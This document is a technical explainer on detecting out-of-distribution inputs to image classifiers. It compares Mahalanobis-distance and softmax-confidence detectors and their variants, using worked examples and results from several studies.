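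Bitterwolf and colleagues tested completely black images, such as a broken camera might produce, on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The Mahalanobis detector accepted all of them, while softmax confidence rejected them all. This may be because a blank image has an embedding near the average of all the classes. Such an embedding would lack the variation that puts ordinary images about 1,024 from their own centroid, so it could be closer to several centroids than ordinary images are to their own.

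### Overconfidence far from the training data

The best-known result on overconfidence concerns inputs far from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

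As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in a single region. Each logit then changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so the probability of its class tends to 1. The proof covers almost every $x$, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in that region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, delays this effect but doesn't prevent it.

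Some classifiers don't have this flaw. Hein and colleagues also analysed networks whose logits are weighted sums of Gaussian functions, $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2)$, centred on the training examples $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every Gaussian approaches zero, so the logits become nearly equal and the classifier gives each class about the same probability.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. Pearce and colleagues object that multiplying an input is a special way of making it unusual, and question whether a brightened digit should count as out-of-distribution.

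Whichever side is right, the theorem doesn't explain why the classifier is confident about the fur seal. The photograph has ordinary pixel values and its embedding lies close to those of the training data, so even a classifier whose confidence fell with distance from the training embeddings would be confident about it.

### How confident are classifiers about near inputs?

Hein and colleagues also measured the average softmax confidence of networks with standard training on several test sets. The results are older and use small images, but they cover both related and unrelated out-of-distribution datasets for the same networks.

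| Training set | Its own test images | Related outside set | Unrelated outside set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | Handwritten letters: 82.1% | Clothing: 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | CIFAR-100: 76.4% | House numbers: 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | CIFAR-10: 56.0% | House numbers: 57.0% |

Confidence was lower on out-of-distribution images, but still far above the 10% or 1% that an even spread over the classes would give. It was higher on letters than on clothing, as expected, because letters look more like digits. However, the CIFAR networks were slightly more confident about house numbers than about the related photographs, so resemblance is not the only cause of high confidence.

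Training a network against overconfidence on noise can leave it just as confident on photographs that resemble the known classes. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to spread its probability evenly on noise images, including noise altered to raise the confidence as far as possible. Average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10.0% on noise and from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers, but it stayed at 76.4% on the more similar photographs in CIFAR-100.

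Softmax confidence does work as a detector in many tests, and the reasons why also explain where it fails. Pearce and colleagues note that AUROCs between 75% and 99% are typical, even though nothing in the training objective asks for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They attribute this to two effects:

- The evenly spread weight vectors leave a large region between the classes where confidence is low.
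- The network filters for the features that distinguish its classes. Much as in the familiarity hypothesis, an outside input that lacks them tends to produce a short embedding or an unusual mixture of features. Either one can put it in that low-confidence region.

They summarise both effects in an approximate formula for the confidence:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\big(-\lVert z \rVert\,(\tfrac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta)\big)}$$

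Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\lVert z \rVert$ is the length of the embedding, and $\theta$ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector it matches best. All weight vectors have length one. With ten classes and made-up values, a sea lion whose embedding has length 10 and cosine 0.9 gets a confidence of 99.96%. An oak tree, with length 4 and cosine 0.6, gets 66%. A fur seal has most of the sea lion's features, so its embedding might have length 9 and cosine 0.85, which gives 99.8%.

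Two experiments by Pearce and colleagues support this account. In the first, they trained a network on three classes of digits, with its last-layer weights either frozen in various arrangements or trained freely. Every version was about 99.5% accurate, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weights were good at detecting pictures of clothing as out-of-distribution. In the second, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns it was most confident about had recognisable traces of digits, which is good evidence for the filtering effect.

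Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of failure lowers AUROC. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small-image datasets and tested it on the other four. A softmax-based score averaged an AUROC of 88.4%, and a density fitted to the embeddings averaged 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to outside inputs that land in confident regions away from the training data, like the embedding at (3, 10), and to known classes that overlap. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points short of 100% to outside inputs whose embeddings overlap with the training data, as the fur seal's does. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, the two figures were 2.0 and 17.5 points.

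The 7.4 points are an upper estimate, because a better density estimate might recover some of them. But most of the outside datasets were unrelated to the training data, and overlap probably accounts for more of the failures when every outside image resembles a known class.

### Uncertain about the label or about the input?

Li and colleagues argue that a detector based on confidence mistakes label uncertainty for OOD uncertainty, and they show errors in both directions.

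Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they contain objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and compared them with the outside images of ImageNet-OOD. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This subset is deliberately hard, but ambiguous images also make detection worse in an ordinary test because they lower the threshold. If the classifier splits its probability evenly between two labels for a tenth of the known images, a detector that accepts 95% of known images has to accept some with a confidence of 50%, so it also accepts every outside image above 50%.

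A classifier can confidently label images that belong to none of its classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified them as trucks, with almost exactly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. Dogs look nothing like trucks, but with two classes the confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and for the dogs that difference happened to favor the truck class.

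Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the known data and three outside collections. The average miss rate at 95% was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for the largest logit, the entropy of the probabilities and the *energy score* (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits). These averages include both near and far collections. On ImageNet-OOD alone, softmax confidence missed 83% of the images when the network was a ResNet-18 and 56% when it was the largest network.

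Li and colleagues attribute these misses to low uncertainty, but a miss doesn't require a confident prediction. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' example, where the threshold is 38%, an outside image labelled with 40% confidence would count as a miss. The high miss rates show that confidence separates the two groups badly, but networks could miss two thirds of outside images without being nearly certain about them.

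One of Li and colleagues' examples of confident error is doubtful. All the logit-based scores performed at about chance level on the "striped" category of the Textures collection, but Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that these pictures often show a zebra's stripes. Zebra is an ImageNet class, so contamination may explain the result.

It is unclear whether zebras explain the whole result. If they scored like average ImageNet photographs, an otherwise perfect detector would fall to chance only if every picture showed a zebra. However, zebras may be easier to recognise than most classes. If half the pictures showed zebras, and the AUROC was 30% on those and 70% on the rest, the overall AUROC would be 50%. Scoring the category again without the zebras would show whether they explain the result. The dogs labelled as trucks avoid this problem because the training classes included no dogs.

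### Does combining the signals help?

A score computed only from the smallest distance and the confidence might detect an input that is unusual on just one of them, but it can't detect a fur seal for which both values are typical of sea lions.

Li and colleagues tested the simplest combination, Hybrid-Add, which puts the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax confidence on a common scale and adds them. This improved detection for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding the scores can catch an out-of-distribution input that one of them misses. For example, the distance would flag the embedding at (3, 10), and the low confidence would flag the black images. However, adding the scores also makes an ambiguous photograph of a known animal look more like an out-of-distribution input.

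Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested the reverse problem of finding a classifier's mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Softmax confidence combined with entropy ranked wrong predictions above correct ones with an AUROC of 0.9235. Adding distance from the predicted class's centroid lowered this to 0.8814, and distance alone reached 0.8224. It makes sense that distance helps little here, since mistakes on known images mostly reflect uncertainty about the label.

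The drop probably results more from the fitting than from the distance. Gogulapati combined the scores with logistic regression, which could have given the distance zero weight, but had only 76 wrong predictions to fit it. The study used one network and a simpler distance than Mahalanobis, and it included no outside images. Its result is therefore a warning about familiar but ambiguous inputs, and it did not test the other three combinations.

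Other methods use more information from the embedding. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, measures how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data. It turns this amount into the logit of an extra class in the softmax, so the probabilities of the known classes no longer have to sum to one. In the two-dimensional example, the main direction is the horizontal line through both centroids. The embedding at (3, 10) is 10 away from that line, so ViM can reject it even though the original classifier is certain. The fur seal is only 1.5 away, which is not unusual.

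Kim and Yoon compared ViM with several other scores, including their own MahaVar, which adds an embedding's distance to the nearest class and the variance of its distances to all the classes. Their ImageNet results, averaged over three networks, include two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard. SSB-hard consists of classes closely related to ImageNet's, though many of its images show training classes. The table gives miss rates at 95%.

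| Score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83% | 74% | 52% | 62% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85% | 74% | 48% | 51% |
| ViM | 84% | 70% | 39% | 35% |
| Mahalanobis distance, embeddings scaled to length one | 78% | 62% | 22% | 35% |
| MahaVar | 76% | 59% | 16% | 36% |

ViM's miss rate was 27 points lower than that of softmax confidence on Textures, but only 4 points lower on NINCO and slightly higher on SSB-hard. This is the pattern to expect if ViM mainly helps detect inputs whose embeddings contain something unfamiliar.

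MahaVar builds on the version of the Mahalanobis detector that first scales embeddings to length one, and it lowered that version's miss rates on both near sets by about 3 points. Its variance term resembles a confidence score because both depend only on differences between distances. With two classes, the variance is exactly a quarter of the squared difference between the two distances, which gives 225 for the fur seal and 0 for the embedding at (0, 1). With a thousand classes, the two measures diverge because softmax gives almost no weight to a class much further away than the nearest one, while the variance counts every class equally. MahaVar could therefore reject an accepted and confidently labelled fur seal if its distances to all the other classes were unusually even.

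In Kim and Yoon's theory, which assumes idealised neural collapse, the variance is lower for an outside input only if part of its embedding lies outside the space spanned by the class centroids. Because every embedding has length one, that part leaves less length for the part inside the span. If the network describes a fur seal entirely with features of known classes, its embedding has no part outside the span, so the variance can't identify it as an outside input. Consistent with this, the average AUROC rose by about 1.2 points for two of the networks but by only 0.3 points for ViT-B, whose thousand centroids span all 768 dimensions of its embedding space. The variance alone isn't a good detector, with an average AUROC of 59.9%.

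Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, look for a signal in the part of the embedding that doesn't affect the winning logit. They split the embedding into a component along the predicted class's weight vector and a *residual* at right angles to it. For each class, they average the residuals of some training images to get a typical direction. Their score adds the energy score to the cosine between a new input's residual and the typical direction of its predicted class. An image can have a logit and distance typical of a sea lion while its residual points away from the typical sea lion direction, so the score can in principle detect out-of-distribution inputs that distance scores accept and the classifier labels confidently.

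With Swin-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the combination raised the energy score's AUROC from 79.1% to 83.1% on SSB-hard and from 84.4% to 90.9% on NINCO. A Mahalanobis distance on embeddings scaled to length one also reached 90.9% on NINCO, so the residual doesn't always add information that a good distance lacks.

Perpendicular parts of an embedding can still vary together. Yang, Kim and Bahk therefore can't conclude from the geometry alone that the two parts of the score, which come from perpendicular parts of the embedding, fail almost independently. In the reported tests, the two parts of the score had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40. The classifier also uses the residual. When a thousand weight vectors are evenly spread, each is almost perpendicular to all the others, so the logits of the other 999 classes depend almost entirely on the residual.

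In a harder test, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, adding the residual lowered the energy score's AUROC from 79.2% to 77.4%. Yang, Kim and Bahk explain that when outside classes are extremely similar to known ones, their residuals point in the same directions as those of the known classes.

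## Why can the distance miss a difference that the embedding contains?

When an outside class is extremely similar to a known one, its embeddings may contain no usable trace of the difference. But the distance can also miss a difference that the embeddings do contain, as it did with the handwritten digits that could be detected from the logits. Suppose a network has learned a feature for thick coats from its dog classes, and fur seals lie on average 4.5 standard deviations from the sea lion centroid along that direction. Fewer than one sea lion in 100,000 lies that far out. A detector that measured only the coat would miss under 1% of the fur seals. But the Mahalanobis distance combines deviations along hundreds of directions, and ordinary variation along the others can mask the difference in coat.

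### The distance as a sum

For an embedding of $D$ numbers, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has $D$ perpendicular *eigenvectors* $v_1, \dots, v_D$. Measured from their class centroids, the training embeddings are uncorrelated along these directions, and the *eigenvalue* $\lambda_d$ is their variance along $v_d$. Inverting the matrix only inverts the eigenvalues:

$$\Sigma = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \lambda_d\, v_d v_d^\top, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{\lambda_d}\, v_d v_d^\top$$

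Putting the second expression into the Mahalanobis distance gives

$$\mathrm{MD}_c(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{\big(v_d^\top (f(x)-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Each term averages 1 over the training images, so the least variable direction adds as much to a typical image's distance as the most variable one, whether or not it helps tell animals apart.

### A shift of 20 among 640 directions

Take an embedding of 640 numbers and rescale it so that every direction has variance 1. If the classes are Gaussian, a sea lion's distance is a sum of 640 independent squared standard normal variables, each with mean 1 and variance 2. Shifting such a variable by $a$ before squaring it raises the mean to $1 + a^2$ and the variance to $2 + 4a^2$. Let $\delta$ be the sum of the squared shifts for a fur seal. Then the distances have these means and variances:

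- Sea lions: mean $D$, variance $2D$.
- Fur seals: mean $D + \delta$, variance $2D + 4\delta$.

The coat's shift of 4.5 standard deviations makes $\delta$ about 20. Only this total matters, so spreading the same shift over several directions would give the same result.

The AUROC is the probability that a random fur seal has a larger distance than a random sea lion. The difference between the two distances has mean $\delta$ and variance $4D + 4\delta$. Treating it as normally distributed gives

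$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{D+\delta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

| Directions | Sea lions: mean (variance) | Fur seals: mean (variance) | AUROC | Miss rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 640 (1,280) | 660 (1,360) | 0.65 | about 85% |
| 10 | 10 (20) | 30 (100) | 0.97 | about 10% |

With 640 directions, the sea lions' distances have a standard deviation of 36, so an extra 20 has little effect. Each additional direction without a shift adds 4 to the variance of the difference in distance but doesn't change its mean. To reach an AUROC of 0.97 with 640 directions, the squared shift would have to be about 99.

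The embedding still separates the two animals almost perfectly. A score that used only the coat coordinate would have an AUROC of 99.9%, no matter how many other directions the embedding had.

The Mahalanobis distance can also miss a shift because it divides the shift by a large variance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) hypothesizes that this happens with unfamiliar artefacts in images. If changes in an artefact's colour move the embedding along directions where the training data already vary a lot, the distance gives those changes little weight and may miss them.

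### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

Ren and colleagues looked for dilution in a real network. They trained a Wide ResNet, whose embeddings have 640 numbers, on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the outside set. They averaged each term of the sum separately over the known and the outside test images. The averages were clearly larger for the outside images along the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about the same for both sets along the other 520. The terms from those 520 directions made up a large part of the total, and the distance had an AUROC of only 74.98%.

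Ren and colleagues improved detection by using only the directions with the largest variance. The AUROC peaked at 79.72% with 76 directions and fell as they added more. They found the number 76 by trying every value on the outside images, which a detector in use couldn't do.

The improvement is much smaller than the Gaussian calculation suggests. An AUROC of 75% over 640 directions corresponds to a squared shift of about 35. If the whole shift lay in the top 120 directions, using only those directions should give an AUROC of about 92%. Dilution therefore seems to explain only part of the failure. Some CIFAR-10 images may have no shift at all, because the network has no feature for what is new about them. Real embeddings also violate the assumption that the directions are independent and Gaussian, for example because embedding lengths vary from image to image.

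### Subtracting a background

The relative Mahalanobis distance is an attempt to remove the uninformative directions without choosing a cut-off. It compares two explanations of an embedding $z = f(x)$. One is the Gaussian for class $c$, with density $p_c$. The other is a background Gaussian with density $p_0$, whose mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ come from all the training data regardless of class. The log densities are

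$$\log p_c(z) = -\tfrac12 \mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \tfrac12\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac D2 \log 2\pi$$

$$\log p_0(z) = -\tfrac12 \mathrm{MD}_0(x) - \tfrac12\log|\Sigma_0| - \tfrac D2 \log 2\pi$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of $\Sigma$. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x) = -2\log\frac{p_c(z)}{p_0(z)} + \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

So the relative distance amounts to a likelihood ratio, and it is low when the embedding is much more probable under one class than under the training data as a whole. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Cowan and colleagues, 2025) writes out the last term explicitly. That term is the same for every input and every class, so it doesn't change the ranking.

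To see why shared directions cancel, we need the relation between the two covariance matrices. As Yang and colleagues note, the total covariance is the covariance within classes plus the covariance between them:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B, \qquad B = \sum_c \beta_c (\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top$$

where $\beta_c$ is again the share of the data in class $c$. Consider an eigenvector $v_d$ along which all the centroids have the same coordinate. The matrix $B$ adds nothing there, so the variance is $\lambda_d$ in both $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$. The overall mean has the same coordinate as the centroids, so the embedding's gap is also the same. Both distances then contain an identical term for this direction, and the subtraction removes it.

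Where the classes do differ, part of the term remains. In the simplest case, a direction is an eigenvector of both matrices, with variance $w$ within classes and $b$ between them. The plain distance gives the squared coordinate a weight of $1/w$, and the relative distance gives it $1/w - 1/(w+b)$. The second weight is the first multiplied by $b/(w+b)$, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between classes. For example, a direction where that share is 10% keeps 10% of its weight.

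This also limits how much of the embedding the relative distance can use. The difference between the two inverse matrices is $\Sigma^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} B\, \Sigma_0^{-1}$, and $B$ has rank at most $C-1$ for $C$ classes. With CIFAR-100, the relative distance therefore depends on at most 99 combinations of the 640 features, which is close to the number of directions (120) that separated the two datasets.

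On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%, slightly better than the best cut-off, and Ren and colleagues needed no outside images. Softmax confidence, a simpler score, reached 80.14%, so most of the gain only brought the distance level with it. The similar results are less surprising given that the 99 combinations also determine the class probabilities of a Gaussian classifier. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC rose from 88.49% to 89.71%. The gains were larger on genomes and, for a network without fine-tuning, on customer requests.

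Dividing by the background density also helps when the densities aren't Gaussian. Ren and colleagues modelled both densities with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a more flexible density, and the division raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 76.10% to 78.34%.

They also built an artificial example in which dilution is the only problem. Two classes lie at −1 and +1 along the first of 1,024 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. The outside inputs lie at −3 and +3 along the first direction and are distributed like the classes in the other 1,023. The first direction alone separates them easily, because they are centered 8 standard deviations from the nearest class. Yet the plain distance had an AUROC of only 83.13%, close to the 83.4% that the formula above predicts for a squared shift of 64. The relative distance had an AUROC of 100%,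 because it keeps 94% of the first direction's weight and cancels the other directions.

### What the subtraction throws away

In that simulation, the outside inputs differ from the known ones along the same direction that separates the known classes. Suppose we instead leave the outside inputs at −1 or +1 in the first direction and shift them by 8 standard deviations in the second, where the two classes do not differ. The plain distance would still have an AUROC of about 83%. The relative distance would fall to 50%, because it cancels the only direction in which the outside inputs differ from the known ones.

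The dogs and sea lions at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) show the same effect. The background variance is 10 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The embedding at (3, 10) has a plain distance of 100 and a background distance of 100.9, so its relative distance is −0.9. The plain distance is large enough to reject this embedding easily, but the relative distance is the same as for an embedding exactly at the sea lion centroid.

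Something similar happens with real images. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of house numbers with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 93.92% with all 512 directions, 88.09% with only the nine of largest variance, and 94.05% with those nine left out. The directions most useful for detection carried little information about the known classes. A classifier given only the nine main directions of the training data, computed without subtracting the centroids, was 94.1% accurate, while one given the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

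The background distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$, used as a detector on its own, also had an AUROC of 93.92% on the house numbers. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues found an AUROC of 52.88%, close to chance. Subtracting the background distance makes sense there, because it mostly measures variation that known and outside images share, but on the house numbers it contains nearly all of the signal.

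Fine-tuning can remove the advantage even on near-OOD images. The table shows AUROCs from Ren and colleagues, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outside data. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| Network | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100 only | 75.0% | 81.1% | 80.1% |
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 71.4% | 81.8% | – |
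| ViT-B/16, no fine-tuning | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

On the fine-tuned ViT-B/16, the plain distance did slightly better than the relative distance, with 94.42% against 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the features that don't distinguish the classes, which would leave little for the subtraction to cancel. Changing the embedding by fine-tuning improved the plain distance's result by 27 points, about twice the gain from switching to the relative distance on the same network before fine-tuning.

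Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, report the same pattern with ImageNet as the known data. The relative distance helped most for networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across twelve ImageNet-trained transformers, the plain and relative distances had the same average miss rate, 37.2%.

### Choosing directions with the outside images in hand

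Li and colleagues tested how much a detector could improve if the useful directions were known, using the four ImageNet networks from their Oracle experiment. For each outside collection, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the known and outside embeddings together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC.

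This improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear Oracle. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the avoidable error on these networks comes from irrelevant features, meaning directions that don't help separate the outside images.

The selection doesn't carry over to other outside images. For ViT-S/16, keeping only the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made ImageNet-OOD images easier to detect but Textures and iNaturalist images considerably harder to detect.

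The example with 640 directions shows how both results can arise. In the sea lion data, every direction has variance 1, so PCA has no basis for ranking the coat direction above the others. If we add an equal number of fur seals, the variance along the coat direction rises to 6, because an equal mixture adds a quarter of the squared shift. PCA then ranks the coat direction first, and keeping 32 components raises the AUROC for fur seals from 0.65 to about 0.92. But if another animal's equally large shift lies in one of the 608 discarded directions, its AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.50.

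The example also shows that the outside images help twice in this test, first by influencing the components and then by determining how many to keep. The 10-point gain is therefore larger than one could expect from choosing among directions computed from the known data alone.

Li and colleagues also tried two methods, the relative distance and ViM, that use only known data to reduce the effect of irrelevant directions. With ImageNet-OOD as the outside set, both helped on the ResNets, but on the vision transformers they made little difference or made results worse. This may be because a thousand centroids can span all 768 directions of a ViT-B/16 embedding, so that no direction cancels completely. That can't be the whole explanation, since the centroids can also span all 512 directions of a ResNet-18 embedding.

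### Why the known data can't settle the choice

The best possible score is the likelihood ratio $p_{\mathrm{out}}(z)/p_{\mathrm{in}}(z)$, but we can estimate only the denominator from the training data. The known data are identical in the two versions of the simulation, yet the best detector depends on whether the outside inputs differ in the first direction or the second, because it uses that direction. We can't determine which direction that is from the known data, however much we have.

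Statisticians face the same trade-off with Hotelling's $T^2$ test, which uses a Mahalanobis distance to decide whether the average of a sample differs from a given value. Perlman (2019) explains in *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's T2-test* that it is the most powerful of all tests whose result stays the same when one rescales or mixes the variables. A test on one or two variables can beat it if one already knows which variables shifted, but no test beats it for every possible shift. Because the full distance uses no knowledge of the outside inputs, it is a reasonable choice when one has none, but it can be a poor choice for any particular kind of input.

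Measurements on real networks show no consistent pattern that could replace this knowledge. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the miss rate using only the directions with the most variance or only those with the least. Some networks needed only a few of the most variable directions, while others needed most of them. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best mainly with low-variance directions. *MaRS* (2026) reports a similar result from a pathology test. In the leftover part of the representation that its method scores, the outside images deviated on average 1.64 times as much in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones, relative to the variance of the known images. Ren and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR.

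A detector built from known data alone therefore relies on an assumption about how new classes differ. Linderman and colleagues make this assumption explicit for the relative distance by comparing the distance with a statistical model in which an input can always come from a new class, whose centroid is drawn at random from the background Gaussian. If the known classes are compact and have many examples each, the relative distance closely tracks the model's log-odds that an input belongs to a known class rather than a new one. The assumption suits new classes that differ from the known ones about as much as the known ones differ from each other, but a fur seal is much closer to a sea lion than that.

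In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) assume instead that a lookalike deviates along the directions most characteristic of the class it resembles. They find these directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each class, they keep the 16 directions that are most active in its training images. They measure a Mahalanobis distance within those 16 directions, using the class's own covariance, and add it at half weight to an existing detector's score.

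They tested this on SSB-hard and NINCO, using the Mahalanobis distance on embeddings scaled to length one as the existing detector. The average AUROC rose from 79.9% to 81.2% for ViT-B/16, from 74.7% to 78.2% for ResNet-50 and from 78.9% to 80.9% for Swin-T, a small vision transformer. Sixteen random directions gave no improvement for any of the three models, so the known data contain some information about which directions are useful. But the choice of directions isn't the only cause of the gain, because the improvement for ResNet-50 nearly vanished when all classes shared one covariance matrix.

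The gains of 1 to 4 points are also much smaller than the 10 points that Li and colleagues gained with outside images, though the two tests used different networks and outside collections. Adding the score also lowered the average AUROC on three far-OOD sets, from 93.3% to 92.3% for ViT-B/16 and from 93.7% to 93.0% for Swin-T. Across the 18 detectors that Shin and Kim tried on these two networks, losses were most common on Textures, a set of close-up pictures of surfaces with no objects. These pictures deviated little along the directions characteristic of the predicted class.

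## What goes wrong when the training data do not fit the Gaussian model?

The calculations so far assumed, as the detector does, that the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds share one covariance. Real embeddings depart from both assumptions, and some networks' embeddings depart much further than others'. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, labels 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance on its embeddings misses 58.2% of the images in NINCO. With a slightly less accurate ViT-B/16 (84.5%), it misses only 31.3%. Müller and Hein attribute the difference mainly to the lengths of the embeddings.

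### Checking the two assumptions

If a class is Gaussian, its embeddings can't vary much in length. Let $\lambda_d$ be the variance along direction $d$ and $\mu_d$ the centroid's coordinate there. The squared length of an embedding then has

$$\text{mean} = \sum_d \big(\lambda_d + \mu_d^2\big), \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_d \big(2\lambda_d^2 + 4\lambda_d\mu_d^2\big)$$

Suppose embeddings have variance 1 in each of 1,024 directions and their centroid is 20 units from the origin. Their squared length then averages 1,424 with a standard deviation of about 60, so 95% of them have lengths between about 36 and 39.

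Müller and Hein drew random samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's embeddings and compared their lengths with those of the real embeddings. The real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and had a long tail. Extreme values along single directions were also more common than in a Gaussian.

Extreme values inflate the covariance. Suppose 99% of sea lions have variance 1 along the coat direction and the other 1% lie 10 units from the centroid. The overall variance is then about 2, so a coat difference of 4.5 units adds about 10 to a fur seal's squared distance instead of 20. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) starts from the problem that training outliers in the direction of some out-of-distribution inputs can make those inputs score as closer.

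Müller and Hein tested the assumption that all classes share one covariance by measuring the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over directions and classes. The result was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT-B/16, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared value by about 50% and 22%, respectively. Sampling 1,200 images per class from identical Gaussians would give only about 0.002, so chance can't explain these differences.

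When some classes are more spread out than others, a shared threshold is looser for the compact ones. Suppose the training images are half beavers and half sea lions, and the sea lion embeddings are twice as long and spread twice as far in each of 1,024 directions. If the variances are 1 and 4, the shared variance is 2.5. A typical beaver then has a squared distance of about 410 from its class centroid, and a typical sea lion about 1,640. The threshold that accepts 95% of all the images is about 1,730, and almost every image it rejects is a sea lion. An unfamiliar animal could be twice as far from the beaver centroid as a typical beaver and still be accepted.

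With SwinV2-B, the detector rejected known images from only 634 of the thousand classes. If it rejected images at random, about 920 classes would have at least one rejected image among their 50 test images.

### Why short embeddings pass

For SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance rises with the length of the embedding, whether or not the image belongs to a known class. Müller and Hein tested this by rescaling the embeddings of the NINCO images but not those of the ImageNet images. The detector flagged every NINCO image when they doubled the lengths, and accepted every one when they halved the lengths or shrank them to zero.

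The example with 1,024 directions shows how a vector of zeros can look like a familiar animal. A typical training image has a squared distance of 1,024 from its centroid, and the threshold is about 1,100. Suppose an outside image's deviation from the centroid has a squared length of 1,300 and is at right angles to the centroid, whose own squared length is 400. If we multiply the image's embedding by $\alpha$, its squared distance becomes $400(1-\alpha)^2 + 1{,}300\,\alpha^2$.

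| Scale factor $\alpha$ | Squared distance | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,600 | rejects |
| 1 | 1,300 | rejects |
| 0.5 | 425 | accepts |
| 0 | 400 | accepts |

The training images lie in a thin shell about 32 units from the centroid, and almost none lie closer. The detector rejects only inputs that are too far from the centroid, so it accepts anything inside the shell, including the origin, which is 20 units from the centroid.

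This is probably why all-black images can pass as in-distribution. A blank image gives the network's filters little to respond to, so its activations are weak and its embedding is short. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the ConvNeXt that accepted every black image under the Mahalanobis distance also accepted every white and grey one. A score based only on the angle between embeddings, not their length, rejected all of these images on the same network.

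Short embeddings explain less about why the detector misses lookalikes. Many NINCO images have short embeddings in SwinV2-B, and the detector accepts them. But across the networks that Müller and Hein plotted, NINCO embeddings were often longer than ImageNet embeddings, which should have made them easier to detect. Thresholds that are too loose for some classes may account for more of the misses.

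### Scaling every embedding to length one

The repair that Müller and Hein propose, called Mahalanobis++, divides each embedding by its length:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

After scaling the training embeddings to the same length, one recomputes the centroids and the covariance, then scales the embedding of each new input in the same way. In the example with beavers and sea lions, the scaling removes the difference in spread, so one covariance fits both. It also moves short embeddings out of the empty interior and onto the same sphere around the origin as all the others.

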